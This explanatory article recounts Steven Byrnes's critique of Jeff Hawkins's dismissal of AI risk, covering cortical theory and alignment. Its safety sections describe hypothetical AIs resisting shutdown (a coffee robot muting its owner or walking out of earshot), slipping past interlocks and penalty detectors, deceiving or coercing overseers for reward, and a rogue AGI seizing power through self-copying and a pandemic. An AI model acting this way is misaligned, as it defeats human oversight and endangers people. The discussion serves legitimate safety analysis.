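# How the AI alignment community received Jeff Hawkins's arguments on AI risk, and Steven Byrnes's critique

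## The theory of the brain that Hawkins and Byrnes share

Jeff Hawkins is an American engineer and brain theorist who co-invented the PalmPilot, a handheld computer of the 1990s. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he argued that people will soon be able to build intelligent machines that work on the principles of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, and that these machines pose no existential threat. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, reviewed the book the same year. He agreed with most of what Hawkins wrote about the brain but not with his claims about safety, which makes it possible to identify fairly precisely where their reasoning differs.

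Hawkins came to neuroscience from the computer industry. According to the Computer History Museum's *Jeff Hawkins*, he founded Palm Computing in 1992 and later co-founded Handspring, which made the Treo smartphone. In 2002 he founded a neuroscience institute, now the Redwood Center at Berkeley. He published *On Intelligence*, his first book about the brain, in 2004, and co-founded Numenta in 2005 to reverse-engineer the neocortex. In January 2025 Numenta announced on Business Wire that its brain-based AI work would continue in an independent nonprofit, the Thousand Brains Project, led by the scientist Viviane Clay with seven full-time employees. Hawkins is its research adviser and a board member.

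Byrnes earned a doctorate in physics at Berkeley and worked from 2015 to 2021 at Draper, a nonprofit engineering laboratory near Boston. In a 2022 Brain Inspired interview (*BI 151 Steve Byrnes*), he said he had taken up AI safety as a hobby about four years earlier, hoping to learn enough to leave intelligent comments on other people's blog posts. He has worked on it full-time since March 2021, first on grants and then at the research organisation Astera. He gives Hawkins full credit for first interesting him in the idea that neuroscience might lead to human-like AI.

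Byrnes's review appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of the arguments about AI risk took shape, and on the Alignment Forum, its companion site for technical research. The people who write there form the core of what outsiders call the alignment community. The community was small at the time, and Byrnes told the podcast Brain Inspired that perhaps one or two hundred people in the world worked full-time on alignment problems.

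Four of the community's terms recur throughout the dispute. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is software with humans' flexible understanding and problem-solving ability. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers intend. Reinforcement learning is a method in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. The code that computes the score is the reward function, and in animals some innate circuits, such as those for pain and hunger, serve the same function. A program can score well without doing what its designers wanted. Byrnes's favourite example is a robot arm that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it were grasping.

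### Two claims that bring brain-like AGI closer

Hawkins used to hold symposia of about 35 scientists and ask each of them how long it would take to understand the neocortex. He recalled in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Jeff Hawkins* (2019) that the typical answer was 50 to 100 years, though some people said 500 and some said never. The pessimists have good reasons, since one mapping study distinguished 180 areas in the cerebral cortex alone, and the rest of the brain contains many small, specialised organs. In reply, Hawkins makes two claims that each reduce what an engineer would have to copy.

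Hawkins calls the neocortex, which is about the size of a dinner napkin and 2.5 millimetres thick, the "new brain", and he puts it at 70 to 75 per cent of the human brain's volume. He calls everything else the "old brain", which regulates breathing and heartbeat, controls walking and running, and produces hunger, anger and lust. He attributes perception, language, mathematics and engineering to the neocortex. His example is a crocodile, which finds its way about and cares for its young without a proper neocortex but shows nothing close to human intelligence. In his view, someone who wants to build an intelligent machine rather than an artificial animal can ignore the old brain's complexity, apart from a few interfaces.

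The neocortex does an enormous range of things, but Hawkins follows the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who argued in 1978 that all of it works on one principle. In Mountcastle's account, one area handles vision and another hearing because the first receives input from the eyes and the second from the ears. If this hypothesis, called cortical uniformity, is right, most of the intricacy of an adult cortex is learned, and the learning algorithm could be simple by comparison. Artificial neural networks already work this way. Programmers write a fairly short training procedure, and training sets millions of numerical values that nobody designed. An engineer who found the cortex's procedure would not need to know how an adult brain processes the sounds of English, because the machine would learn that from hearing speech.

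Hawkins offers four pieces of evidence for uniformity:

- The detailed circuitry looks remarkably alike in visual, language and touch regions, and even across species. He grants that the proportions of cells vary and that some regions have an extra cell type.
- The human neocortex expanded within a few million years. Hawkins thinks this too short a time for evolution to invent several complex new abilities, but long enough to make more copies of something it already had.
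- In people born blind, the visual cortex takes on other work. Hawkins also cites an experiment in which researchers rerouted an animal's visual input to a different part of the developing cortex, and that part became visual.
- People program computers and make ice cream, and evolution never selected for either.

These pieces of evidence differ a good deal in strength. The examples of programming and ice cream show that the brain as a whole can learn things evolution did not prepare it for, but a brain with several general learning algorithms could do that too. The findings on blindness and rewiring bear more directly on whether the cortex uses a single algorithm, because the same tissue does a different job once its input changes. The anatomical evidence is open to dispute. *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* (2011), which itself builds on the idea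 of cortical columns, cites the neuroscientist Pasko Rakic's warning that columns differ dramatically across the cortex in size, cell composition and function.

Byrnes has since added his own argument in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, a chapter of his online series that he last revised in January 2026. He observes that the six-layered neocortex changes gradually into simpler, three-layered cortex. He argues that a single algorithm with different settings in different places could produce this gradual change, but that two unrelated algorithms would not blend with something useful at every step between them.

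Even perfect uniformity would not make the algorithm simple, since a circuit might repeat across the whole cortex and still be too complicated to understand. A reader of the review raised this point. Byrnes answered, and repeats in the later series, that a procedure capable of inventing quantum mechanics cannot consist of special tricks for the ancestral environment, and must draw on very broad regularities, such as that patterns recur and that things are often made of other things. This is an argument from plausibility, and he concedes that the large-scale wiring could be rather complicated. He suggests that future researchers could copy the wiring from the neuroscience literature without understanding why it is arranged that way.

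### Columns, reference frames and the coffee cup

Hawkins had already written most of this in 2004. His newer book adds a proposal about what the repeated circuit computes. The proposal's unit is the cortical column, a small patch of cortex taken through its full depth. In *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells*, Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019) think of a column as covering about a square millimetre of surface, but stress that the name is a convenience and that columns have no physical boundary. The human neocortex has room for roughly 150,000 of them. Hawkins proposes that every column learns models of whole objects, whereas on the usual view early regions of cortex detect simple features such as edges and only later regions recognise objects.

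A column receives input from a fingertip as the finger explores a coffee cup. Some of its cells represent the feature the skin detects, perhaps a curved edge. Others represent where the fingertip is on the cup, in a coordinate system attached to the cup, which Hawkins calls a reference frame. When the finger moves, an internal copy of the motor command updates the location, and the column can predict what the finger will feel next. With enough touches, the column builds a model of the cup, which is a stored set of features at locations.

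The mechanism comes from grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that track an animal's position in a room. One group of grid cells repeats its activity at regular intervals across the floor, so identifying a place takes several groups with different spacings. If each group distinguishes 20 positions before repeating, ten groups together distinguish about 20<sup>10</sup>, or ten trillion.

A person can often identify an object with one grasp of the whole hand but needs several touches with a single finger. The theory explains this by "voting", in which long-range connections link the columns and their combined activity narrows the candidates to objects that fit all the evidence. If one fingertip's input fits a cup or a bowl and another's fits a cup or a jug, only a cup fits both. Thousands of columns hold models of the same cup, which is why the theory is called the Thousand Brains Theory.

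Some of this has experimental support. Researchers have found grid-like activity in the frontal cortex of humans and in the touch cortex of rats. The claim that every column contains such cells is much larger, and so far it is a hypothesis. *The Thalamus as a Blackboard for Perception and Planning* (2021), which uses Hawkins's theory in its own proposal, describes the topic as unsettled. Byrnes's agreement with Hawkins does not depend on these details, and his review skips most of them. In the comments, he wrote that Hawkins belonged among any ten authors to read on the cortical algorithm, but that if he could pick only one, he would choose Dileep George, a co-founder of Numenta.

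### Byrnes's first reaction, and the twenty-year estimate

Byrnes first wrote about Hawkins in a 2019 post on the Fridman interview. Cortical uniformity impressed him most, though he could not see where a uniform cortex would store human instincts. He also said that far too many people claim to have found the secret of the brain for him to put much weight on any one claim. On balance, he became slightly more inclined to expect AGI of this kind soon, but he worried that it would be hard to inspect. He estimated that if a brain-like system stores trillions of separate elements, interpreting one second of its thought might take a thousand person-years.

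In that interview Hawkins said machine intelligence would arrive "definitely in an under 20 year time frame" if, over the next five years, he could convince other people that his ideas were right and show machine-learning researchers that they should pay attention. Otherwise he did not know how long it would take, although he was sure it would not take 50 years. The five years ended in 2024 with little sign that he had convinced the field. Most researchers were by then scaling up transformers, the design behind large language models. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, notes that this design owes little to the brain. The under-20-year forecast has therefore lapsed by its own condition, but that is little evidence about whether his theory of the cortex is correct.

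Byrnes was dismayed by the end of the interview, where Hawkins dismissed existential risk from AI as the worry of people who have no idea what intelligence is. The disagreement bothered Byrnes less than his impression that nobody had ever explained the arguments to Hawkins correctly. He took this as a reminder of how much outreach the alignment community still had to do.

### What the 2021 review corrects

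By the time of the review, Byrnes had read much more neuroscience, and he predicted that the talk of old and new brains would infuriate neuroscientists. "New" is the wrong word because the mammalian neocortex is closely related to the pallium in other vertebrates, which is well developed in birds and reptiles, including Hawkins's crocodile. The biologist Paul Cisek traces the pallium back to the earliest vertebrate brains. The mammalian version also doesn't seem to have special abilities. Tegan McCaslin compared bird pallium with primate neocortex and found no obvious difference in intelligence for a given number of neurons. The neurons are arranged differently in birds, but Byrnes points out that cell types and connections, not spatial layout, define an algorithm.

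The neocortex also relies on other parts of the brain for thinking. There is as strong a case that the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain), basal ganglia, cerebellum and hippocampus play a part in language and reasoning as there is for the neocortex. Hawkins counts all four as old brain, but the thalamus and cerebellum grew massively in humans relative to chimpanzees, just as the neocortex did.

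Hawkins has since moved in the same direction on the thalamus. In *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025) acknowledge that the original theory did not explain what the thalamus contributes to cortical computation, and they now treat its role as essential. A reader who tilts her head by 20 degrees can still read easily, even though the letters reach her retina at an unfamiliar angle. To explain this, they propose that cells in the thalamus rotate the signal for each cortical column before the column compares it with learned models of letters. They cite recordings from monkeys in which some neurons in the primary visual cortex kept the same response to an edge when the experimenters tilted the animal. The proposal still needs direct tests. If it is correct, an engineer following Hawkins would have to copy part of the old brain as well as the neocortex.

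Byrnes nevertheless called Hawkins "correct in spirit". The argument that brain-like AGI may be near still works if the neocortex is old and depends on other parts of the brain, as long as intelligence lives in parts that run a comprehensible learning algorithm and the remaining complexity is mostly dispensable. Byrnes therefore divides the brain by whether each part "learns from scratch". A part learns from scratch if its output is at first no more useful to the animal than chance, and becomes useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A neural network with random initial settings meets this definition, and a blank flash drive trivially does too.

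| Part of the brain | Hawkins | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Neocortex | New brain | Learns from scratch |
| Hippocampus, striatum (the main part of the basal ganglia), cerebellum | Old brain | Learn from scratch |
| Thalamus | Old brain | Largely a working part of the cortex's algorithm |
| Hypothalamus, brainstem | Old brain | Do not learn from scratch; supply innate drives and reflexes |

Byrnes estimates that the learning parts, which he calls the Learning Subsystem, make up more than 90 per cent of the human brain's volume. He has revised the subsystem's boundary as he has read more. He originally included the whole telencephalon, the large front division of the brain, but in 2024 he removed one of its components, the pallidum.

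Learning from scratch differs from the doctrine of the blank slate because the genome still specifies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the speed at which different areas learn. There is also innate behaviour in the brainstem, where mice have a circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run. Learning from scratch does not require a uniform cortex, since fifty thousand patches of cortex could each learn from scratch with a different algorithm. But if the cortex is uniform, Byrnes cannot see how its regions could come to do such different things except by learning them.

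### Who accepts learning from scratch

Byrnes found it surprisingly hard to find out what neuroscientists think of the hypothesis, because few of them frame the question this way. An older colleague told him that it sounded like the nature-versus-nurture debates of the 1990s, which everyone had grown tired of.

Byrnes lists connectionist computational neuroscientists, who model the mind with networks of simple units, among the hypothesis's supporters. One of them, Randall O'Reilly, has explicitly endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes expects that Hawkins and George would accept most of the hypothesis, and he thinks *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), by George Ellis and Mark Solms, makes the division closest to his own. He lists as opponents the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven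 Pinker, who hold that evolution built specialised modules into the mind. People who speak of "evolutionary pretraining" also reject the hypothesis, because they suppose that the cortex starts life with useful behaviours. A third group, which includes the neuroscientist Tony Zador, discusses innateness for the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex and brainstem might differ. Most of these placements are Byrnes's guesses about what people would say, and he calls the list a caricature.

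Newborns should provide the best test of the hypothesis, because if the cortex is useless at birth, other parts of the brain must produce everything adaptive that a newborn does. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and acquires it slowly over the first year and beyond, as the hypothesis predicts. But the experiments are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue or stick out their own at anything interesting, including flashing lights. And a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. Byrnes says his confidence comes mainly from years of assuming the hypothesis and finding that it keeps yielding satisfying explanations, but that gives a sceptic no particular reason to share it.

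The theory has some outside support. The essay in Asterisk calls cortical uniformity "popular in neuroscience", largely adopts Byrnes's division of the brain, and cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would be expected if detailed, species-specific instructions had evolved there and the cortex were a more generic learner. But the cortex could still contain innate modules, since a few cell types could in principle form many different circuits. The essay's author considers the theory far from validated in its details.

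If Pinker's side is right, evolution built content into the cortex that engineers would have to reproduce or replace, and brain-like AGI is probably further off than Hawkins supposes. Byrnes thinks that unlikely, but he does not adopt Hawkins's date. He says he does not know whether scientists will understand the learning parts of the brain well enough for AGI within 20 years, and that it could take five years or a hundred.

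## Hawkins's arguments against AI risk and Byrnes's answers

Hawkins discusses the danger from AI in "The Existential Risks of Machine Intelligence", a chapter of about ten pages in *A Thousand Brains*. He repeats his complaint from the Fridman interview that people who warn of the danger do not understand intelligence. That charge is hard to bring against Byrnes, who agrees with most of Hawkins's theory. Byrnes thought each of the chapter's arguments was the start of a plausible plan for avoiding catastrophe, but that the plans looked much harder once he tried to fill in the details.

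### A map has no goals

Hawkins compares the neocortex, which learns a model of the world, to a map. People can use the model for good or ill, but "a map has no motivations on its own". An artificial neocortex would have no ambitions either unless its designers added some. This is a good answer to one common fear, that a machine will start to want power or survival simply because it has become intelligent. In people, those wants come from the old brain, which Hawkins does not propose to copy.

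Byrnes agrees with all of this. But Hawkins also wants machines that carry out tasks, and he remarks that nobody would want to send robots to build on Mars and then find them lying around in the sunlight. Designers therefore have to give the machines goals, and Byrnes asks what code they would write to do so.

Hawkins uses an imaginary conversation to explain how the old brain and the neocortex interact. The old brain says it is hungry. The neocortex replies that it knows of two places with food, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live, and it has no preference between them. The old brain associates tigers with danger, so it releases chemicals that in effect tell the neocortex to drop the idea of crossing the field. Byrnes turns the story into a design in which an artificial neocortex proposes plans and a module he calls the Judge approves or rejects them.

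The Judge can't be very intelligent. If it understood the world, it would itself be an intelligent machine that needed its own motivation, and the designers would face the same problem again. Byrnes therefore assumes that people write the Judge as fairly simple code, which has to evaluate plans it cannot understand. Suppose the Mars robot needs an oxygen machine, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant, but there isn't any. The neocortex has to come up with ideas, and the Judge has to favour the ones that might lead to a lubricant without knowing what a lubricant is.

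Byrnes's solution is a database that the Judge fills in backwards from the goal. At the start, the Judge values only the finished colony. When the neocortex imagines an oxygen machine helping to build the colony, the Judge records the neural pattern for "oxygen machine" as probably good. It can then do the same for the gear, and then the lubricant. The Judge stores a value for each pattern without understanding what the pattern represents. Byrnes believes the human brain has a mechanism like this. He does not know how to make the Judge value a Mars colony in the first place.

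A system like this can go wrong in two ways. The first is outer misalignment, in which the Judge's code fails to express what the designers want. Byrnes imagines a machine that runs a company, whose shareholders threaten to sue unless the code counts only a higher share price as good. The machine makes good business decisions for a year or two, but as it learns more, it works out how to hack the stock exchange and set the price to infinity, and it secretly prepares to stop anyone from undoing the hack. Byrnes expects readers to object that share price is an obviously foolish goal, so he asks them for a better one and the code to express it. Even designers with a sensible goal would have to approximate it in terms a simple module can compute.

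In inner misalignment, the values stored in the database differ from the values the Judge's code would assign to the real outcomes. Byrnes's example is Hawkins himself, whose book has a subsection called "How the neocortex can thwart the old brain" and recommends doing so. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins plans to do this yet sees no difficulty in giving machines a similar motivation system.

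Humans are the only working case of the design, so the example is decent evidence that learned values can diverge from innate ones. It is less clear how this happens. Byrnes rejected a commenter's suggestion that people have separate "new brain motivations". He thinks an urge to eat candy and an urge to be someone whom children look up to are the same kind of thing, and that both draw on innate drives. If so, Hawkins's wish to thwart his old brain must come partly from his old brain. The review doesn't estimate how far a machine's values would drift, which is an empirical question.

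Another commenter disputed that the Judge must be simple, expecting it to be a complicated neural network trained to recognise patterns, with no need for motivations of its own. Byrnes was open to the idea and said he had simplified the review for readers new to the subject. He also allowed for a tower of AGIs steering other AGIs, though he did not know what to put at the base. He was unsure how to train the network, and questioned whether 5,000 examples of corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and 5,000 examples of the opposite would teach it the right distinction.

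The commenter's point weakens the review's argument somewhat. If designers can train the Judge, its model of the goal need not be as crude as a line about share prices. Whether it would be accurate enough depends on how well the training carries over to situations outside the examples, which researchers can only find out by experiment.

### Safety features

Hawkins expects engineers to build safeguards into intelligent machines, as they routinely do with other products. His car normally responds to the pedals, but if it detects an obstacle he is about to hit, it overrides him and brakes. Engineers did not have to solve any deep problem about the car's motives before adding such features.

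Byrnes favours safeguards and tries to design one, an interlock that prevents an AGI from copying itself. The interlock might detect and block any attempt to copy the AGI's source code. If the interlock is intelligent, it needs a motivation of its own. If it is simple, an AGI that wants to copy itself will use its much greater intelligence to look for a way around it, whereas a car never tries to defeat its brakes.

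Byrnes would install the module anyway, especially for the machine's "early childhood", when it might do something dangerous by accident. He thinks the module would keep working in a highly intelligent machine only if the machine wanted to keep it, in which case the machine would even repair it. But to make the machine want that, designers need to know how to install motivations. The alternative is an interlock that no intelligence can break. AI theorist Marcus Hutter and his colleagues have sketched one with airtight boxes, laser interlocks and Faraday cages, which block radio signals. Byrnes thinks it could work, but that nobody should talk about it as if it were automatic braking.

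His argument that a weak safeguard gives little protection against a capable machine is sound, provided the machine already wants to get past it. Byrnes addresses whether it would want to when he discusses instrumental convergence.

At a Numenta research meeting in August 2020, Hawkins commented on *Human Compatible*, a book about AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. One participant suggested, as a safeguard, that the machine should propose each action and wait for a person to approve it. Byrnes replied on the company's public forum that this would be an amazing leap forward if anyone could make it happen. He wrote that the programmer of a brain-like AGI would control the learning algorithm's settings, some of its inputs, its outputs and perhaps its reward signals, but that he did not know how to set these so that the machine would always disclose its plans truthfully and without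 manipulation.

A forum member objected that nobody can prevent a problem that doesn't exist yet, and pointed out that scientists restricted human cloning only after they had cloned other mammals. Byrnes answered that forethought only has to produce better decisions about research than no forethought would, even if it gets some things wrong.

### The coffee robot

Hawkins argues that a machine with a harmful goal would cause a catastrophe only if it met two improbable conditions. It must accept a first request and ignore all later ones, and it must be able to commandeer enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it. He asks why anyone would design a machine that ignores later requests. At the 2020 meeting, he said that he too might pursue something aggressively but would say OK if someone asked him to stop.

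Byrnes's answer is that nobody has to design it. Instrumental convergence, an idea he credits to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, is the claim that many different goals give a capable agent the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and keeping its goal unchanged. Russell's example is a robot that wants to fetch coffee and wants nothing else. Its owner walks over to ask for tea instead, and the robot sees him coming. Some invented numbers, which are only an illustration, show what happens next:

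1. The Judge scores each plan by the chance that coffee arrives.
2. If the robot hears the new order, it will start to want tea. Coffee will arrive only if the owner changes his mind again, so this plan scores 0.05.
3. If the robot mutes its microphone, it will carry on and fetch the coffee unless it spills it. This plan scores 0.90.
4. The Judge approves the higher score, and the robot mutes its microphone.

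The robot would willingly fetch the tea once it had the new goal. But it chooses between the plans before its goal changes, while the Judge still scores everything by coffee. Hawkins's remark about saying OK doesn't account for this timing. Byrnes compares the robot to a novelist halfway through a masterpiece, who would refuse brain surgery that removed the desire to write fiction.

Designers could subtract a penalty, say 1, whenever the robot ignores its owner. Muting the microphone then scores 0.90 − 1 = −0.10 and hearing the order still scores 0.05, so the robot listens. Any penalty above 0.85 would work. Hawkins is right to the extent that designers can remove the bad incentive if their code can recognise it. But the code has to detect when the robot has ignored someone. If it checks whether the microphone is off while the owner is speaking, the robot can avoid the penalty by leaving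 the microphone on and walking out of earshot.

| Plan | Chance of coffee | Penalty applied | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear the new order | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Mute the microphone | 0.90 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Leave the microphone on and walk out of earshot | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |

If the programmer adds a rule about distance, the robot can search for a plan that the new rule misses. A perfect detector would solve the problem. The disagreement between Hawkins and Byrnes is therefore about how hard it is to write or train a detector that holds up against a machine looking for gaps in it, a question that can't be settled by the arithmetic.

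A real machine would not necessarily behave like the coffee robot, either. Hawkins took Russell to be saying that a machine with an objective will always find a way to prevent people from stopping it, and Byrnes himself thought that claim much too strong. To take control of its own off-switch, a machine needs foresight, awareness of itself and its surroundings, and the ability to reason across different domains. Researchers were trying to build systems that lacked one or another of these, though nobody had worked out exactly how.

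In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the use of instrumental convergence to argue that AI will seek power. He notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a leading statement of the idea, first claims that certain sub-goals would help agents with a wide range of goals, then concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The coffee example establishes the first claim for one robot, but it supports the conclusion only by assuming that the robot wants nothing except coffee. According to a summary of his *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes now considers instrumental convergence likely, though not inevitable, in sufficiently capable reinforcement-learning agents that care about how the future turns out.

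In 2020 Byrnes had given two reasons why someone might nevertheless end up with a single-minded machine. The first is commercial and academic pressure. A single measurable goal makes it easy to tune a system, beat benchmarks and please investors, and up to a point it probably is the most effective way to reach the goal. That changes only when the machine becomes capable enough to resist control, which a struggling start-up may not foresee. The second is that a machine able to edit its own connections might delete the desires that compete with its strongest one at that moment. Byrnes resolves to give up pork every time he reads about how farmers confine pigs, but the resolve always fades. If he could edit his brain, he might make it permanent. He offered this as a possibility, since no animal has ever had such control over its own cortex.

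A forum member replied that a machine with a sufficiently complete model of the world would never have one overriding goal, and that a coffee-fetching machine that stumbles over a baby is not an AGI. Byrnes answered that a broad understanding of the world helps with almost any goal, so a machine could have both that understanding and one overriding goal. Hawkins's own map argument supports Byrnes here. If a model of the world contains no goals, improving the model won't give the machine kinder ones, and a machine that knows the baby is there would still need a reason to avoid it.

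### Could a machine seize enough resources?

Byrnes says much less about the other thing Hawkins considers improbable. Hawkins argues that a machine could resist everyone only if it controlled most of the world's communications, production and transport. He says it might use blackmail if someone put it in charge of nuclear weapons, but that people already guard against that kind of danger from one another. No single person or organisation can control the whole internet, he argues, and launching a nuclear missile takes several people.

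Byrnes's only real reply in the review is the rest of the story about the company, in which the machine copies itself around the internet and earns money. It hires freelancers to mix and mail chemicals, without telling them that they are helping to make a pandemic virus, and it hacks military robots to hunt down the survivors. Byrnes does identify a gap in Hawkins's argument here, because a machine that can copy itself and pay people does not need to start out in control of anything. But the story does not show how likely this outcome is, and Byrnes does not argue in the review that each step would work or that nobody would notice.

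Other writers address this half of the question more directly. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have incentives to seek power over humans if the agents' objectives were problematic, and he evaluates a six-premise version of the case. Holden Karnofsky, in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (Cold Takes), cites his earlier arguments that AI systems could try to defeat all of humanity and succeed, though he does not think this is inevitable.

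An anonymous reader's notes on *A Thousand Brains* summarise two further points from the chapter. Hawkins holds that superhuman intelligence is impossible, since no machine could surpass people in every field and knowledge keeps changing. The reader objects, reasonably, that a machine would only need to learn much faster than people do. Hawkins also considers self-replication a far greater threat than intelligence. If instrumental convergence is right, the two threats are connected, because an intelligent machine may copy itself to protect whatever goal it has.

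Byrnes also posted his review on Numenta's forum, under the title *My "Thousand Brains" book review*. One of the first people to reply took up the same question, objecting that the story gives one machine godlike power while everyone else has none. In reality, the commenter argued, the FBI and the Department of Defense would have AGIs too, and these would treat the rogue as a threat. Byrnes asked what code the commenter would write for the Judge if they were a programmer at the FBI. The Judge takes up a tenth of a new supercomputer and has to make the machine follow properly issued orders in letter and spirit, while the other nine-tenths runs a cortex-like learning algorithm. Byrnes's answer shows that rival AGIs would not remove the need to solve the motivation problem, but it does not show that they would fail to contain a rogue. He had said in 2020 that people hope good actors' machines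 will protect everyone from bad actors' machines, but that it is hard to know whether attack or defence would have the advantage.

### Many rewards, and a reward for obedience

The same forum member first answered Byrnes's question by proposing to reward the FBI's machine for the number of rogue AIs it caught, but admitted that this had the same kind of flaw as rewarding share price. He settled on the view that a motivation system should use many signals, as animals' brains do. A machine in charge of a company could gain reward from the share price and lose it for every lawsuit. Several signals are harder to trick than one, but a penalty for lawsuits could lead the machine to hide harm to avoid being sued. Byrnes had also pointed out in 2020 that humans have many conflicting goals and still sometimes plan for years towards one of them, as Hawkins has done with understanding the brain.

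In the forum's best objection, a member argued that the coffee robot wanted to please its owner by doing what he asked, and never wanted coffee for its own sake. If he asked for tea, its goal would not change, so it would have nothing to protect. Byrnes agreed that "do whatever my owner wants me to do" was a good goal, without the obvious problems. He said that finding a good way to give a robot this goal would be a giant leap forward.

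Another participant thought the robot could learn obedience from experience if its owner punished it for being bull-headed. Byrnes took this seriously enough to work through a version in which the programmer holds a remote control with "good" and "bad" buttons. The robot might learn to like any of three things:

- It might like the programmer's approval, which leads to a press of the button. It may then deceive the programmer when it expects to get away with it.
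- It might like the programmer pressing the button, whatever the reason. It may then enslave the programmer and force him to press it.
- It might like the button being pressed, by anyone. It may then kill the programmer and press the button itself.

In ordinary training the three motives would produce the same behaviour and earn the same rewards, so the programmer could not tell them apart by watching. Byrnes did not know which the robot would learn, or whether it would learn all three and end up with conflicting motives. He thought the button was promising only if researchers learned to identify a machine's motives from its internal workings, so that they could reward it for doing the right thing for the right reason. His argument is that all three motives fit the training, and researchers would still have to discover which one a given learning algorithm would favour.

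### A cortex that only answers questions

One forum member suggested that Hawkins may have had in mind something like a slice of artificial cortex in a dish, with no drives at all, in which case the whole problem would disappear. A person could ask it whether it will rain next month and use its prediction to decide what to do. A commenter on the review made a similar suggestion and called such a system the perfect "tool AI", meaning an AI with no goals of its own.

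Byrnes had been enamoured of this idea for a month or two a couple of years earlier, and he gave three reasons for becoming less enthusiastic. He came to believe that it did not provide the safety guarantees he had first expected. He doubted that people would settle for it, because they want robots and a life without work. He also did not think the world could agree to forgo these without conclusive proof that machines with goals would cause a catastrophe.

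Byrnes's third and most important reason was that a cortex without rewards might not be very capable. He pictures the cortex as a crowd of small models that gain influence in two ways, by predicting correctly and by leading to reward. Some predictions make themselves true. If predicting "I will move my arm" moves the arm, the prediction is always correct, so accuracy cannot help the system choose between moving the arm and keeping it still. Designers don't want a tool AI to move anything, but Byrnes thinks accuracy also cannot help it decide what to think next, such as whether to break a hard question into parts or give up on a dead end. Without rewards, the system could give immediate answers, as the language model GPT-3 did, but might never learn to work through a difficult problem.

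This is a conjecture about capability, and Byrnes did not want to discourage others from pursuing the idea. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train language models to reason through hard problems, which fits his expectation but doesn't prove that reward is indispensable. In any case, the reading does not fit Hawkins very well, because the robots he describes building things on Mars would have to do more than answer questions.

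### Hawkins's response

Hawkins is not known to have replied to Byrnes's review, and no one in the forum thread about it speaks for him. He did answer a different review of the book, in *Response to Bill Rowe Review*, after Rowe and a colleague invited him to comment. He also discussed AI risk and the alignment problem with the podcaster Sam Harris in July 2021.

In an early 2025 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 281*), Hawkins made much the same map argument. He rejected the idea that an intelligent system will automatically start to want things, and he called it nonsense that his machines might run out of control and take over the world. In his view, the risks come from how people apply the technology. His point about wanting things does not answer Byrnes, who had never claimed that a cortex would develop desires by itself. But Hawkins also said that someone has to give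 the machine its goals from outside and that people need to be careful when doing so, though he did not say how they should do it.

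## How the critique became a research programme

When Byrnes reviewed *A Thousand Brains* in 2021, he thought he might be the only person working on how to give a brain-like AGI safe motives. The next year he published "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety", a series of 15 posts on the subject, which he substantially revised in January 2026.

In his review, Byrnes had asked what code a programmer should write for the Judge, the module that approves or rejects an artificial cortex's plans. In the series, he asks the same question in terms of reinforcement learning. He explains in *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* that the builders of a brain-like AGI will have a slot in their source code for the reward function and can put whatever they like in it. He argues that if they choose the wrong code, the machine won't care whether its programmers or anyone else lives or dies,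 and that nobody yet knows what the right code is.

Byrnes does not recommend building such a machine. He compares himself to earthquake safety workers, who prepare for earthquakes without wanting them.

### From the Judge to the Steering Subsystem

In the series, the Judge's counterpart in the brain is the Steering Subsystem. It consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and it sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in autumn, while a person's might reward gaining status, so similar learning algorithms produce very different behaviour. Similarly, the same machine-learning program can learn chess or Go, depending on its reward function.

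The Steering Subsystem does more than the Judge did. It can produce behaviour without the cortex, and it has its own senses, including a second visual system in a part of the brainstem called the superior colliculus. Byrnes would copy this duplication in an AGI, though some people regard it as clumsy design by evolution. The visual cortex learns its categories after birth, so the genome cannot specify in advance which cortical neurons will respond to an approaching bird, and cannot connect them to an escape reflex. It can instead connect the reflex to a separate, innate detector.

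Like the Judge, the Steering Subsystem has no concept of learned ideas such as a colleague or a debt. The review handled this with a database of values. The series proposes circuits called Thought Assessors, which the essay in Asterisk describes in some detail. Each assessor receives signals from many neurons in the learning parts and predicts one thing the Steering Subsystem is about to do, such as trigger laughter. Connections that improve the prediction survive, and the rest weaken. A baby laughs at tickling because an innate circuit detects a little danger in a safe setting. With experience, the laughter assessor could come to respond to an awkward remark that involves no physical danger. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of assessors, including one that predicts how rewarding a thought is overall.

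The essay cites some evidence from animals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older tutor, so a reward can depend on something the bird has learned. Both findings fit the theory but could also fit others. The essay's author warns that, without a better map of the brain, researchers testing the proposal would be searching without knowing where to look.

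### A shorter answer to Hawkins

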